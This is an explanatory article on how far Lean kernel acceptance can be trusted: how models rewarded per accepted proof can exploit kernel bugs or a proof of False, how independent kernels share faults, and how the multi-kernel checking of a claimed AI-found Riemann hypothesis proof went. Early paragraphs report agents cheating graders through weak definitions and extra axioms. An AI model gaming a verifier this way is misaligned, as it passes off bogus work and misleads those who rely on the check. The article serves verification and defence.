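None of the three faults that Selsam reported would affect someone who only wanted to prove a theorem. People who write proofs by hand have little reason to send the kernel malformed definitions or to overflow a counter. They also usually want to understand the theorem, and a false proof would embarrass them.

A model rewarded for each accepted proof is rewarded as much for exploiting a bug in the kernel as for finding an honest proof. Suppose it finds an honest proof of a theorem once in 1,000 attempts and a way to exploit the kernel once in 100,000. About 1% of its accepted proofs will then be bogus. If the theorem is harder and the model finds an honest proof only once in a million attempts, the figure rises to 91%. If the theorem is false, every accepted proof will be bogus. The kernel is equally reliable in all three cases, but its acceptance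 is weaker evidence of an honest proof when the theorem is harder to prove.

Training can make this worse, because a proof of False can be used to prove every theorem, while a valid proof usually helps with one theorem and perhaps a few similar ones. A model that discovered a proof of False during training would be rewarded each time it used it, and would quickly learn to use it everywhere.

Most of the faults described above were found by people looking for them, so they are not evidence that models attack the kernel when asked for an ordinary proof. The agents that built ATLAS and took the Vero tests cheated by simpler means, such as weak definitions and extra axioms. But graders are closing off those routes, which makes the kernel a relatively more attractive target. The same models also make the kernel safer when users report the faults the models find. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed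 the Collatz fix, suggested that two reports came so close together because models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

### When independent checkers share a fault

Comparator's description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a correct Lean kernel among the tool's assumptions. If a second kernel, nanoda, also runs, only one of the two needs to be correct, because both must accept a proof. If each kernel accepted one false proof in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would accept only one false proof in a million.

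But different kernels often have related mistakes. lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, also had the Collatz fault because its code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel. nanoda's code is independent, yet it accepted the false proof that exploited the test for statements. Two programmers who implement the same complicated rule can easily overlook the same case.

Kernels can also depend on the same underlying software. The August memory fault could affect the official kernel because that kernel runs on Lean's runtime, which nanoda does not use. Even when two kernels have unrelated bugs, someone who knows about both can write one proof that exploits a different bug in each, as the Collatz disproof shows. The one-in-a-million figure applies to accidents, not to a search for a proof that passes.

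Shared tests help to find such faults. The Lean Kernel Arena runs many kernels on the same valid and invalid proofs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker “nanoda”*, nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones. It also checked all of Mathlib in 16 minutes, so an independent check of an ordinary project takes very little time. However, the tests include only the kinds of false proof that somebody has thought of.

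Two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with a proof that they never accept a false theorem. The proof is relative to set theory, so if either kernel accepted False, set theory would be inconsistent. Some outside assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The proof covers both Lean's logic and the way the kernel applies it. Ordinary independent kernels such as nanoda have no such proof, so they could implement Lean's logic perfectly and still accept a false theorem if the logic had a flaw.

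Such a proof is still limited, because con-leche is written in Lean and depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. The proof about lean-zip did not prevent a fault in that runtime. con-ron is written in Rust, so running both con-leche and con-ron gives some protection against such faults.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post on Xena is addressed to people who read that a proof "is checked in Lean" and wonder what to conclude. It proposes four questions about the code, particularly if a machine wrote it:

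1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The answers can differ, since the papers whose code proves only a side result may pass the last three tests and fail the first. Code can also compile when its main theorem has the right name but states something else, for example because a metaprogram has changed the notation. And because code can influence the environment in which it compiles, confirming that a proof is valid requires separate kernels to check an exported copy.

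A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell easily whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem, unless the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. Checking that Lean accepts the proof can take a lot of memory. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a borrowed machine with 500 gigabytes. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, so most have to rely on someone else's report that a very large proof compiles.

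As of 12 November, nobody had systematically asked all four questions about the Lean code that OpenAI released in October. There is no reason to expect failures, according to Xena, but the phrase "checked in Lean" meant less for those papers than many readers probably assumed.

### The certification of the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. This was a much larger test. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

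*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and no comments. The archive proves five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four statements of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Alpöge decided not to publish a prose version, which had passed 250,000 pages, so there was no paper to referee and everything depended on the formal proof.

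Buzzard's first question was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted before the proof existed. The definition requires the real part of s to be 1/2 for every complex number s at which zeta is zero, excluding 1 and the negative even integers. It excludes 1 because Lean has to give zeta a value there, although zeta has none in ordinary mathematics.

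Robin's inequality gives further support for the same answer. It is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and puts an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5,040. Maier reports that combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation gives a Lean proof of the inequality, which passed a full comparator run. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore read a statement about divisors and logarithms instead.

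Answering the remaining questions required computing power. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they finished on 20 November.

| Time (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
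| 21:19 | con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche's comparison with the trusted statements | All five theorems match |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean, file by file | All accepted |

The axiom listing contained only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This ruled out a doctored copy of Mathlib that changed what the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means. The archive used Lean 4.33.1, which included the July and August fixes.

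Some checks had problems unrelated to the mathematics. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of type in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed with a higher limit. Checkers should report inconclusive results separately from rejections because none of these problems counts as a rejection.

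On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered each of Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers had written the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two tools, comparator and con-leche, had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several kernels had accepted the export, which is plain data, so malicious code in the source files could not affect it.

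The announcement came slightly before the checks finished. It lists Lean's official kernel among those that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, that run was still going the next morning. The kernel stages of the main comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also still going. This mattered little in practice, since Lean's kernel had already accepted every file in the replay and four other kernels had accepted the proof.

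Using several kernels mattered here because some of the code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a definition reaches the kernel. The Collatz fault could be exploited only by skipping those checks, so a sceptic had a specific reason not to rely on the official kernel alone. To pass, a false proof would also have had to be accepted by nanoda, lean4lean and two kernels with soundness proofs.

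Sutherland published the exported proof, so anyone with a powerful enough machine can repeat the check without compiling anything. The proof unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Comparator needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory to check it, while con-leche needs about 50 and takes less than four minutes on 64 threads. Checking it is still beyond a laptop, but far easier than what Buzzard faced with Fermat's Last Theorem.

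The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but do not help anyone see why. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the difficulty in a single estimate about primes. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them outright, so readers still have to go to the Lean code for their proofs.

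On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the number in the original. The next day, comparator confirmed that the statements matched the trusted file, and all six of comparator's kernels accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein ran that check without the sandbox because the university's computers did not allow sandboxing, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.
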